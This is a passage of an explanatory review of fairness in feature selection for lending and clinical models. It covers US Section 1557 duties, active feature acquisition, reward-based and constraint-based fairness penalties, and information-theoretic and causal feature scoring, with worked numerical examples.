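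Removing the group's influence is the right correction if the one-point difference comes from under-reporting. If the patients really have less pain, people with different needs get the same treatment. The method makes the same correction in either case, so someone still has to decide whether the group's influence is an error.

The correction barely reduced expected benefit, but the uncorrected policies were only slightly better than random assignment. On a measure of total expected benefit, the policies that used a sensitive attribute scored 56.9 to 57.3, the corrected ones 56.9 to 57.1, and random assignment 56.5 to 56.7. Scores for a single method typically varied by about 0.3 between runs. For ethnicity, the policy that used the attribute did slightly worse than the one that did not. The validation data also covered only about 41 patients, and a model had to generate the imagined decisions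 because nobody can observe them.

### What US law requires of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS issued a rule applying it to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI models. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* reproduces the text. Hospitals and insurers must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

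The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. The HHS Office for Civil Rights judges what is reasonable partly by size, so it expects more from a large hospital with its own IT department than from a small practice. It also treats race as a more suspect input than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

Enforcement was in doubt before the May 2025 deadline. The American College of Radiology noted that HHS was reorganising and had taken down several online compliance guides. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. The decision did not affect the ban on discriminatory tools, and in June 2026 HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age and disability.

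It may matter more that, in July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the 1964 law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that an unintended racial disparity no longer counts as discrimination under Section 1557 either.

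The same change removed a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. A hospital that adds race to a model to correct an underestimate for Black patients has therefore lost one possible defence.

The duty to identify risky tools applies only to tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic. It covers a model that uses race, but probably not one that uses past spending, missed appointments and postcode, even if those features together reveal race. The general ban still covers both models. But if automated feature selection drops race and keeps the proxies, a hospital may no longer have to check the model under this duty.

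## What changes when the system chooses which questions or tests each person gets?

In per-person acquisition (also called active feature acquisition), the system chooses features while the applicant waits. It asks one question or orders one test, then uses the result to decide whether to request another. A salaried applicant with a long credit history might get a decision after two questions, while a self-employed applicant might also have to send in tax returns.

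### When to ask and when to stop

The system has two parts. A predictor estimates the outcome from whatever answers are available, however few. A policy uses the same answers to choose the next action, which is either to acquire one more feature or to stop and decide. Each feature has a cost, which can stand for money, delay or discomfort. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, compare ten methods for building such systems. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible, on average over everyone:

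prediction error + α × total cost of the features acquired.

The number α converts the cost of a question into an equivalent amount of error. Suppose each question counts as 5 percentage points of error. An applicant's answers so far leave a 30 percent chance of a wrong decision, and a bank statement would lower that to 18 percent on average. The system asks for the statement because the 12-point reduction is greater than 5. An employer's reference would then lower the chance by only 3 more points, so the system stops and decides.

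A reinforcement-learning agent can learn which features to acquire and when to stop. Its reward subtracts a weight α times the cost of each feature it acquires, and subtracts the prediction error when it stops. Training normally requires past records with every feature filled in, so that the agent can try any question and get the answer.

A designer can instead set a fixed budget, such as four questions for each person. Fixed budgets are easier to interpret, and the effect of a given α is hard to predict. But *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) proves that the best policy with a price per feature does at least as well as the best policy with a fixed budget at the same average cost, because it can spend less on easy cases and more on hard ones. On a diabetes data set, the paper's method reached an F1 score of 0.657 at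 an average cost of 10.84. With fixed budgets, it scored 0.609 at a cost of 9 and 0.661 at a cost of 13.

### Do reinforcement-learning agents ask better questions?

The simpler policies look only one step ahead, picking the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty relative to its cost. They can miss a question that is useless on its own but helps determine what to ask next. For example, knowing whether an applicant is self-employed may barely change the estimated risk, but it determines whether a payslip or a tax return is worth requesting.

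Schütz and colleagues built an artificial data set around this problem. One feature carries no information about the outcome, but it identifies which of five blocks of features is informative. By their formula, a one-step policy needs about 8.9 features on average to predict perfectly, and the best possible policy needs 3.25.

An agent that takes later rewards into account should be able to learn the better policy. Schütz and colleagues show the choices of two reinforcement-learning agents. One learned to acquire the identifying feature, though not always first, and the other never did. Across the whole benchmark, one-step methods were often among the best, while many of the reinforcement-learning agents gave unstable results. One agent did well at predicting deaths in intensive care. When budgets were fixed, using the same subset of features for everyone was among the top-performing methods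 on that data set and two others, one of them about diabetes.

The newer results from Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani at first look more favorable to reinforcement learning. The table gives each method's performance averaged over a range of per-feature costs, and higher values are better.

| Method | 4 artificial data sets | 8 real data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Their new method | 0.894 | 0.705 |
| Reinforcement-learning agent GSMRL | 0.895 | 0.687 |
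| Reinforcement-learning agent OL | 0.876 | 0.623 |
| Best one-step method (GDFS) | 0.664 | 0.682 |

The large advantage is on artificial data sets built to require planning. On real data, one agent was barely ahead of the best one-step method and the other was well behind. With fixed budgets, both agents were behind. The new method also plans ahead, but its training procedure is more stable and makes use of complete records. On three medical data sets, it learned to use early screening measurements to choose later laboratory or molecular tests, so planning may matter more in medicine than the averages suggest.

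### One stopping rule, two error rates

Choosing features separately for each person can make a system fairer. Bakker, Riverón Valdés and colleagues (2019), in *DADI*, give the example of postcodes, which are closely tied to race in heavily segregated Chicago but much less so in Irvine, California. A system that chooses features for each person could skip the postcode for people in Chicago and still use it for people in Irvine.

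Choosing questions for each person can also be unfair in ways that a fixed subset cannot. Suppose a lender's applicants in group A have long credit files, those in group B do not, and the lender's questions were designed for people with such files. The table shows the share of wrong decisions after each number of questions. For simplicity, everyone in a group has the group's average error rate.

| Questions asked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
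|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 20% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Group B | 40% | 31% | 25% | 22% | 21% |

The system applies the same rule to both groups. It stops when the next question would reduce error by too little to justify its cost, so the effect on group B depends on that cost.

| Price per question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2 questions, 8% wrong | 1 question, 31% wrong |
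| 5 points | 2 questions, 8% wrong | 2 questions, 25% wrong |
| 2 points | 2 questions, 8% wrong | 3 questions, 22% wrong |

At the middle price, the lender spends the same on each group but makes three times as many mistakes about group B, a disparity that an audit of spending would not reveal. At the high price, the lender decides on people in group B after a single question. At the low price, group B answers more questions than group A and still gets much worse decisions. All three results are optimal for their price under the training objective, because it adds up error and cost without regard to who bears them.

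### Asking until the error rates match

Bakker, Tu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* (2021) that a fair decision-maker should keep gathering information until every decision is equally likely to be wrong. They compare this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to find the evidence. In lending, the "burden of uncertainty" would fall on the bank instead of on the applicant with no credit history.

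Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on groups in an earlier paper, *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They wanted an alternative to randomisation, a known way to equalise error rates. If a model is wrong about 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, replacing a quarter of group A's decisions with coin flips raises group A's error rate to 20 percent without helping anyone in group B.

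Their alternative varies how much information the system gathers. In one version, each group has its own limit on features, perhaps ten for urban households and twenty for rural ones. In the other, the system questions each person until the estimated probability is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, until further answers stop helping, or until it runs out of features. The predictor is a random forest, and neither version uses reinforcement learning.

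Researchers tested group budgets on US census data about income and on a Mexican survey of 70,305 households, where the task was to identify the 36 percent below the poverty line. They aimed to equalise one type of error between the groups while keeping the risk estimates accurate for each. At the same average number of features per person, group budgets gave both groups substantially fewer errors of both types than randomisation did.

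Equalising both types of error at once is harder. It worked for the poverty data, for German credit applicants grouped by age, and for 906 adults in a heart-disease data set. Individual thresholds tended to do better than group budgets, and both usually did better than randomisation when information was limited. On the census data, however, no combination of budgets and cut-offs equalised both between white and non-white people.

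More questions help only if the answers are informative. In the invented example, even four questions leave 21 percent of group B's decisions wrong. The lender could bring the error rates close to equal by asking group B four questions and group A only one, which would leave 20 percent of group A's decisions wrong. Compared with asking everyone two questions, this lowers group B's error rate by 4 points and raises group A's by 12. That is better than coin flips, because group B gains something, but the gain is small next to group A's loss. Finding a question that is informative for people without credit files would help more.

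### Guaranteeing a group a minimum benefit

In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020) model a lender that maximises the total benefit of its loans, subject to a minimum benefit for each group. They avoid equal error rates as a goal because earlier research found that enforcing them can harm the groups they are meant to protect. The lender decides once whether to screen each applicant further, and pays for screening from the same budget as the loans.

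In the paper's small example, a lender has 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. Each loan costs $400, and screening costs $50 per applicant. Five applicants have credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected benefit of $750. The other eight have no history, and a loan to any of them has an expected benefit of $500, but screening would show that the benefit is $1,000 for about half of them and zero for the rest. Without screening, the lender makes five loans to the applicants with histories, for a total benefit of $3,750. If it spends $400 to screen the other eight, it can afford four loans with a benefit of $1,000 each, for a total of $4,000.

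Screening therefore helps the group that looked worse at first, but the lender makes one fewer loan, and the five applicants with good histories get nothing. A minimum benefit for those five applicants would prevent this.

Cai and colleagues then used the German credit records, treating people who did not own their homes as the protected group. They required $50,000 of the benefit to come from loans to this group. With a budget of $150,000, the best policy produced a total benefit of $119,000 with screening and $102,000 without it. This 17 percent improvement is probably optimistic, because the simulation assumes that the lender initially knows only the protected group's average creditworthiness and that screening reveals each person's true probability of repaying. The probabilities treated as true come from a model fitted to the same records.

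The method also assumes a lender that wants to maximise social benefit, such as a government agency. A commercial lender would consider profit and might find a cheaper way to meet the minimum. But guaranteeing a minimum benefit has a practical advantage over requiring equal error rates, because a lender cannot meet the guarantee by making worse decisions about everyone else. Both this method and group budgets openly use group membership, which carries legal risks in lending, while individual thresholds do not need that information.

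### Extra questions are a burden too

All these methods may request more information from people who are already disadvantaged. *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* acknowledges that confidence thresholds could increase the privacy burden on minority communities, many of which are already over-policed. The sequence of questions can also reveal information about a person, since a request for a third document suggests that the first two left doubts.

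The paper's main reply is that the system collects only as much data as it needs to reach the required confidence, which fits the principle of data minimisation in European privacy law. This is a good answer if the alternative is to collect every feature from everyone. It is less convincing if the alternative is a short list of questions for all applicants, because the system then asks additional questions, mostly of one group.

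Noriega-Campero and colleagues treat all features as equally costly and leave out the burden on the people being assessed, which they suggest including in later work. A feature's cost in the objective can include the applicant's time and loss of privacy, but a higher cost makes the system stop asking questions sooner. In the invented example, increasing the cost from 2 points to 8 spares group B two questions but raises its error rate from 22 to 31 percent.

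The right balance probably depends on the question. Someone who would otherwise be refused a loan may be glad to send in a year of phone bills. A patient may reasonably refuse an invasive test that would improve the prediction only slightly. A system could let people choose whether to provide more, but they would have to be free to refuse without it counting against them.

### Tests that few past patients had

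A system that chooses tests for each person learns the value of a test from past records, and some tests appear in few of them. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, show that a common reward undervalues these tests. In their example, a study of Alzheimer's risk, most patients had cognitive and blood tests, but doctors took spinal fluid mainly from patients at high risk.

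The reward is the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome, measured by entropy. A 50 percent risk has an entropy of 1 bit, and entropy falls towards zero as the risk approaches 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a patient's risk is 50 percent before the spinal-fluid test. So few past patients had a similar result that the records fit a 10 percent risk and a 90 percent risk equally well. The average is still 50 percent, so the entropy is still 1 bit and the reward is zero.

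With more records, the hospital would know which possibility was true, and the entropy would be only 0.47 bits in either case. The test is therefore worth 0.53 bits. The reward doesn't reflect this value because a shortage of data lowers it just as a weak test would.

The correction is to calculate the entropy separately for each relationship between features and outcome that the records allow, then average the results. Kobayashi and colleagues generate many plausible versions of this relationship using models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. They use the corrected values to compare existing acquisition policies, not to train a reinforcement-learning agent.

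In simulations, the correction reduced the bias and made it easier to tell which of two policies was better, especially when many results were missing. On real intensive-care records used to predict sepsis, it reduced the bias but did not improve the ranking of policies. Kobayashi and colleagues think the corrections were too imprecise to change the ranking.

How the corrected value will be used also matters. A hospital deciding whether to order the test routinely should consider how informative the results will be once it has more records. But a patient who takes the test today may gain nothing, because the model still can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 90 percent one.

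Kobayashi and colleagues' result suggests how unequal testing in old medical records could continue, though this is an inference, since they do not examine patient groups. If doctors rarely gave a test to patients in group B, the system will have few records of what the result means for people like them. The uncorrected reward will then undervalue the test for group B in particular, and an agent trained on it will order the test less often for those patients, leaving their future records just as thin.

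The correction might break this cycle, but it depends on two assumptions. Patients like those in group B must have had some chance of getting the test in the past, and the decision to test must have depended only on facts that the records always include. If a doctor dismissed some patients' symptoms without writing them down, the second assumption fails.

### Choosing whose data to collect

A hospital could also fill the gaps by collecting new records. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which people to add to a training set, not which questions to ask an applicant. It selects people without reinforcement learning, scoring each candidate by the expected information about the outcome minus β times a penalty for sensitive information.

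The penalty can apply to what the data reveal about the sensitive attribute, to any relationship between the attribute and the outcome that a model could learn from the data, or to both. Even data that reveal nothing about anyone's sex can lead a model to treat men and women differently if it is later given their sex.

In one experiment, the method chose 400 people from a pool of 6,026 in US census data to train a model that predicts high income. The third column shows how often a second model guessed a person's sex correctly. The fourth shows how much the income prediction changed, on average, when the researchers gave the model the person's sex and then switched it. The last shows the difference between men's and women's average predicted chance of a high income.

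| How the method chose people | Accuracy | Sex guessed correctly | Effect of switching sex | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9% | 75.4% | 5.9 points | 24.4 points |
| Most uncertain outcome, no penalty | 84.1% | 75.5% | 8.6 points | 18.1 points |
| Penalty on revealing sex, β = 10 | 79.6% | 66.3% | 5.5 points | 17.9 points |
| Penalty on both, β = 1 | 75.6% | 65.5% | 3.0 points | 17.8 points |

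The penalties reduced the kinds of information they targeted, but they also noticeably lowered accuracy. Some of the reduction came from learning less about everything. Even compared with random samples that gave the same accuracy, though, a penalty on the relationship between sex and income lowered the effect of switching sex by up to 26 percent.

The penalties had little advantage in reducing the gap between men and women, which the method does not target. Choosing the people with the most uncertain outcomes gave almost the same gap and the best accuracy in the table, but it made the model more sensitive to a person's sex.

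The penalty on relationships could be a drawback for a hospital with few test results from group B. If the same result means a higher risk in group B than in group A, the hospital needs records that show the difference, and the penalty would discourage it from collecting them.

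## Can a fairness penalty in the reward correct the agent?

The standard reward ignores groups, so an obvious fix is to lower the reward whenever a feature subset is unfair. Khadka and Paudel tried this on loan records in *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection*, apparently the only test of such a reward-based selector on credit data. Their penalty applies to the features the agent picks rather than the decisions that follow, which causes most of the method's problems.

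### What the agent earns and loses

The reward has five parts.

| Part of the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| AUC of a model trained on the subset | adds at most 1 |
| A feature on a list of sensitive ones | subtracts a fixed amount, such as 8 |
| A feature linked to a sensitive one | subtracts 3 × correlation ÷ distance |
| Fewer than 8 features or more than 20 | subtracts an amount for each feature outside the limits |
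| A feature the designers prefer | adds a bonus |

The links come from a graph that connects features whose values correlate. In one of the paper's examples, age and gender are sensitive, and the agent has picked age, level of education and income. Age adds 8 to the subset's bias score. Education is linked to age at a distance of 1.5, so it adds 3/1.5 = 2 (the example leaves out the correlation). Income is linked to neither sensitive feature and adds nothing, so the total score is 10.

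Most of the agents described earlier estimate the value of each action. This one adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, using an algorithm called REINFORCE. A neural network receives the current subset and assigns a probability to every possible addition or removal. The system draws one of these at random, trains a random forest on the new subset and calculates the reward. After each episode, it changes the network's weights θ by

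α × Σ G × ∇log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in state s, G is the reward credited to that action, and α sets the size of the step. Actions with high rewards become more likely. The paper's equations credit each action only with its immediate reward, but its outline of the algorithm includes later rewards too. Under the first version, the agent would lose its main advantage over a simple wrapper, which is planning ahead.

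The data came from a public competition run by the lender Home Credit. They contain 742,935 observations and 158 attributes, and cover consumer credit, credit cards, car loans and microloans. The sensitive list included age, gender and marital status, and the agent earned bonuses for total income, credit amount and annuity amount. In the published charts, the agent's subset has a higher AUC and a lower bias score than both a random forest and a logistic regression. Khadka and Paudel conclude that reducing bias need not reduce accuracy, but they give no AUC or bias figures in the text.

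### Why the bias score proves little

AUC cannot exceed 1, so if training used the values in the example, no improvement in prediction could offset the penalty of 8 for including age. The direct penalty would therefore have the same effect as deleting the sensitive features beforehand, which gave uneven results in the four public programmes that Lamba and colleagues studied.

The indirect penalty could be nearly as strict or have almost no effect, depending on how one measures distance. Suppose a feature would raise AUC by 0.01 and its penalty is 3 divided by the distance. The agent then gains from keeping the feature only when the distance is more than 300. But if distance is the Euclidean distance between two columns of standardised data, unrelated columns with 742,935 entries would be about 1,200 apart, and the penalty would be only 0.0025. The paper specifies neither the scaling nor how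 strong a correlation must be to count as a link.

The printed formula also mistakenly adds the indirect penalty, which the text subtracts. With an AUC of 0.75, a subset of education and income should score 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. The printed formula gives 0.75 + 2 = 2.75, so an agent trained on it would learn to select proxies instead of avoiding them. The size penalty has the wrong sign too. These are probably misprints, since the outline of the algorithm subtracts both penalties and the indirect penalty fell during training.

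A larger problem is that the bias score depends only on which features a model uses, not on its approvals, refusals or errors. Two models with the same inputs get the same score, even if only one of them approves men and women at equal rates. The random forest and the logistic regression had different scores, so under the published formula they must have used different features, but the paper doesn't list them. If a comparison model used age, gender and marital status, those features alone would give it a score of 24. The agent would then have a lower bias score simply because its reward had led it to avoid those features.

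The agent chose eight features, and the paper names seven of them. It received a bonus for two of these, total income and credit amount, although the paper warns that income can be a proxy. A third feature rates the client's region, much like the postcode rating in the earlier examples, and a fourth records whether the client lives and works in different cities. Both may carry real information about risk. But the score can detect only links between these features and those on the sensitive list, and it checks one pair at a time, so it can miss features that act as proxies only in combination.

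Khadka and Paudel did not measure the gap in predicted outcomes between groups, although they had each client's age and gender and could have done so. They acknowledge that only validation with real data can show whether the method is useful in practice.

### Penalising the gap itself

A more direct reward would be AUC − λ × gap, where the gap is the demographic parity gap or the equal opportunity gap. The weight λ sets how much AUC the designer will give up to narrow the gap. Unlike the bias score, this reward reflects how the whole subset affects decisions.

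Suppose the lender's agent has found one subset with the postcode rating and another with job tenure in its place.

| λ | Postcode subset (AUC 0.78, gap 0.15) | Job-tenure subset (AUC 0.76, gap 0.05) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.780 | 0.760 | postcode |
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.755 | postcode |
| 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.735 | job tenure |

The ranking of the two subsets flips when λ is 0.2, the difference in AUC divided by the difference in the gap. The designer can't know this number before the search, because it depends on which subsets the agent finds. Choosing a very large λ doesn't solve the problem, because above 5.2 both subsets would get a lower reward than one with no predictive value, which has an AUC of 0.5 and no gap.

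Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, show how much the penalty's weight, λ, can matter in an ordinary predictive model. They used 150,000 credit records to predict serious delinquency, and penalised the model for catching different shares of delinquent borrowers among under-25s and older people. The gap between these shares was 12.7 percentage points without the penalty and 0.15 points at λ = 0.9, with essentially no change in the cost of errors. At λ = 2 it was 48.9 points. A second type of model needed a λ of only about 0.4. The paper's percentages imply that only about 217 borrowers were both under 25 and delinquent, so the original gap amounts to about 28 people.

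The gap widened again because the penalty rewards higher scores for one group relative to the other, even after they are equal. Penalising the absolute size of the gap would remove that incentive. Song and colleagues used smooth substitutes for the actual decisions so that standard training methods could work. The agent has an advantage here because a reinforcement-learning reward doesn't have to be smooth, so it can use an absolute gap counted from actual decisions.

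### A limit instead of a weight

The lender could instead set a limit, such as a gap of at most 0.10, and look for the highest AUC within it. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for limits whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because sometimes no penalty weight leads to the best solution within the limit.

A third subset shows how this can happen. It has an AUC of 0.765 and a gap of 0.10, so of the three, it is the best one within the limit. But a lender would not choose it at any λ, because the postcode subset has the highest reward when λ is below 0.2 and the job-tenure subset has the highest when λ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the third subset scores 0.745 and the other two score 0.750.

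A common way to enforce a limit is to adjust λ during training, raising it while the gap is above the limit and lowering it when the gap is below. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They found that none of 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, although they concede that a finer search might have found one that did. Adjusting the weight during training reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes. This might not help with the three subsets, because λ could hover around 0.2 while the agent switched between the postcode and job-tenure subsets. On a small problem with a similar shape, the plain version of the method does not converge, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in λ.

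For a feature selector, there are simpler options. The system can log the AUC and gap of every subset it tries, discard those over the limit and keep the most accurate of the rest. This works only if the agent visits good subsets within the limit, so the reward should also guide the search towards them. It could penalise only the part of the gap that exceeds the limit:

AUC − γ × max(0, gap − 0.10).

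The postcode subset now scores 0.78 − 0.05γ, while the other two keep their full AUC. The third subset has the highest score for any γ above 0.3. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) uses a similar penalty to choose a policy that meets a minimum level of performance for every subgroup. As the penalty grows, the chosen policy approaches the one that a strict limit would select.

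Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, compared limits on unfairness with penalties for it in predictive models for census income and law-school records. When the approximation of the decisions was accurate, the models closely met the limits on the disparate-impact ratio. The penalties had less predictable effects, and on the law-school data a heavier penalty did not always reduce unfairness. However, adding limits can lower accuracy. On the census data, accuracy was 81.4 percent with a minimum ratio of 0.8 and fell to 75.7 percent with an added limit on a second fairness measure.

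Limits also make the lender's choice easier to check. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 can look like routine tuning, but raising the permitted gap from 5 points to 15 is plainly a decision to allow more inequality. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, but penalties have the same weakness.

### Fairness rewards in other agents

In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) call the understanding of the subject "nascent". Much of the evidence comes from simulations in which the agent performs tasks other than feature selection.

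*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a fairness penalty on agents playing a game in which they grow and eat berries. Half of the agents can move only every second turn, and this slowness represents a sensitive attribute. The method, Fair-PPO, modifies a standard training algorithm by penalizing differences between slow and fast agents, both in the rewards they have collected and in those they can expect. It reduced the disparity in rewards by up to 50 to 60 percent.

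However, under the policy with the least disparity, fast players lost 56 percent of their rewards and slow players lost 53 percent. La Malfa and colleagues define disparity as a difference in rewards, so halving everyone's reward would also halve the disparity. Much of the improvement may have come from lower rewards overall, which does little to help the slow players. Heavier penalties also did not always reduce disparity further. The policy with the least disparity, 0.23, put no weight on past differences and a weight of 0.25 on expected ones. Setting both weights to 1 left a disparity of 0.29.

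Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, avoid choosing a weight in advance. Their agent treats performance and each fairness measure as separate goals and learns a range of non-dominated policies, meaning no other policy it has found is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. People then choose among these policies. This approach would keep all three of the lender's subsets, including the one that no value of λ would select.

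Cimpean and colleagues tested FAReL on simulated hiring and credit-card fraud detection. In hiring, the agent treated men and women nearly equally with a small loss of performance. This was an easy test, because an agent trained only for performance already came close to equal treatment. Fraud detection was harder because the two continents being compared had different fraud rates. There, small differences in performance came with large differences in some fairness measures. Policies that were fair to groups could also treat similar individuals differently, so they recommend measuring both group and individual fairness.

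In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) used real patient data to train an agent to screen emergency patients for COVID-19 from a fixed set of blood tests and vital signs. The agent earned a larger reward for a correct answer when the patient's ethnic group was rarer in the training data. They trained it in Oxford and tested it at three other hospital trusts. The table shows the standard deviation of detection rates across ethnic groups, in percentage points.

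| Test site | Agent without group weights | Agent with group weights | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 4.8 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Birmingham | 15.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Bedfordshire | 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

The group weights helped a lot in Birmingham, somewhat in Bedfordshire and hardly at all in Portsmouth. The improvement in Birmingham was small when measured against an ordinary neural network. The weighted agent also gave more false alarms than the neural network, correctly clearing 51 to 69 percent of uninfected patients, depending on the site, compared with 63 to 80 percent.

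A selector could use similar weights. In the earlier example with 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, feature 1 gave 720 correct predictions in group A and 50 in group B, while feature 2 gave 675 and 80. If each correct prediction in group B counted nine times, feature 1 would score 1,170 and feature 2 would score 1,395, so the selector would keep feature 2, which works for both groups.

### What a convincing test would need

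The cleanest experiment would train the same agent on the same candidate features under three conditions: a reward for accuracy alone, the same reward with the sensitive features deleted, and a reward for accuracy with a penalty or limit on the gap. It should also include a random search that scores the same number of subsets. Any method that logs the gap can pick a fairer subset from its log, so the agent is an improvement only if it finds better subsets than random search does.

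The results should include each group's approval and error rates as well as the gap, since a gap can close because everyone does worse. They should also come from records the agent never used, because an agent that tries thousands of feature subsets will find some that look fair by luck, especially when one group is small.

*findr* (2026), a study of credit-scoring models, lists eight public data sets that differ enough in size to affect how precisely a test can measure approval rates. The study compares applicants aged 25 or under with older ones. The South German data have 1,000 applicants, 19 percent of them in the younger group, and a default rate of 30 percent. If the default rate is the same in both groups, a test on a fifth of the records would include about 27 young applicants who repay. If the model approved 80 percent of them, the standard error of that rate would be nearly 8 percentage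 points. The same calculation for a set of 233,154 vehicle loans gives about 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect the modest changes that feature selection usually causes.

Testing for differences by race or sex is harder, because few public data sets contain both demographics and repayment. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) had to link two sources of US mortgage data, one with applicants' sex, race and ethnicity and the other with repayment. Its final sample was 9,195 borrowers. A lender would still need to estimate repayment for refused applicants, or approve some of them as a test.

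A clinical test of the fairness penalty should use outside hospitals and report errors by ethnic group, as Yang and colleagues did. It would also need a better measure of who was ill than doctors' diagnoses, such as a test given to every patient in the study.

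## What other methods select features fairly, and what do they assume?

Besides adding a fairness term to the reward, researchers have made feature selection take groups into account by scoring features for fairness, testing which ones pass on the influence of a sensitive attribute, asking people which ones are acceptable, and altering features instead of dropping them. None of these four alternatives uses reinforcement learning, although an agent could search among the features that any of them allows. Most date from 2018 to 2023, before the current wave of reinforcement-learning selectors.

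### Scoring each feature for accuracy and disparity

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give each feature one score for accuracy and another for discrimination. For a set of features F, the accuracy measure is the information about the outcome Y that would be lost without F, even if every other feature and the sensitive attribute G remained. The discrimination measure is a product of three quantities:

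D(F) = SI(Y; F, G) × I(F; G) × I(F; G | Y).

SI is the information about the outcome Y that the features F and the group G have in common. I(F; G) is how much the features reveal about the group, and I(F; G | Y) is how much they reveal among people with the same outcome. If any of the three is zero, their product is zero. A feature that reveals someone's group but is unrelated to repayment therefore scores zero. So does a feature that differs between groups only because repayment differs between them.

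Each feature's final score is its Shapley value, or average contribution, which can catch proxies that work only in combination. In the earlier example, the answers to two yes-or-no questions always match in group A and always differ in group B. Each question alone has a discrimination measure of zero, but together they identify the group. If the groups are the same size and 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B repay, the three quantities are about 0.035, 1 and 0.965 bits, and their product, the pair's discrimination measure, is 0.034. Each question's score is half of that, 0.017. Removing either question would make the other harmless, but a lender that drops every feature scoring above a cut-off lower than 0.017 would lose both.

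The combined score is the accuracy value minus α times the discrimination value. Khodadadian and colleagues calculated both values for 5,334 people in the COMPAS reoffending records, with race as the sensitive attribute. The last column, worked out from their figures, shows the α at which each feature's combined score reaches zero.

| Feature | Accuracy value (× 10⁻²) | Discrimination value (× 10⁻⁶) | α at which the score is zero |
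|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,200 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,900 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,900 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,500 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,200 |

The two scales are so different that α has no natural meaning. As α rises, charge degree is the first feature to fall below zero, because it contributes almost nothing to accuracy, even though it has the lowest discrimination value. When the researchers retrained a classifier without each feature in turn, dropping age or prior offences narrowed the gap between the two groups' predictions most, which is consistent with the discrimination values.

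A more basic problem is that a feature's discrimination value can never be negative. In the example based on Lechner and colleagues' proof, adding job tenure closed a 20-point gap between groups, but its discrimination value could not reflect that improvement. The calculation also requires the joint distribution of all the features. Even with only five features of two or three levels each, the COMPAS records average about 12 people for each combination of features, race and outcome. With a lender's 150 features, most combinations would never occur in the data.

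*A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting* (Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte, 2023) presents a later score that needs no trained model or list of attributes known to cause gaps. It measures how strongly each feature depends on the outcome. The method flags a feature that divides people into groups as likely to produce a gap if its dependence is at or above the median. On four data sets, stronger dependence went with larger gaps, and several attributes that researchers usually treat as sensitive produced little disparity. But adding a dozen useless features to the data could lower the median enough to get an attribute flagged. The method also scores features one at a time, so it would miss the pair of questions.

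### Testing for causal influence

A feature can differ between groups for a reason that a lender considers legitimate. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, start from a list of legitimate factors, L, through which a sensitive attribute S may affect the decision. In their credit example, these are the applicant's choices of loan type and duration. A model is fair under their definition if its predictions Y′ would not change when S changed and L stayed fixed:

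P(Y′ | do(S = s), do(L = l)) = P(Y′ | do(S = s′), do(L = l)).

The notation do(…) means setting a value from outside, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. Nobody can run that experiment on race, so the method uses two tests on ordinary records:

1. Keep a feature if it is independent of S once some subset of the legitimate factors is known. The subset can be empty.
2. Keep any other feature that is independent of the outcome once L and the features from step 1 are known.

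The method drops everything else. A small invented credit graph shows how this works, with arrows for causes:

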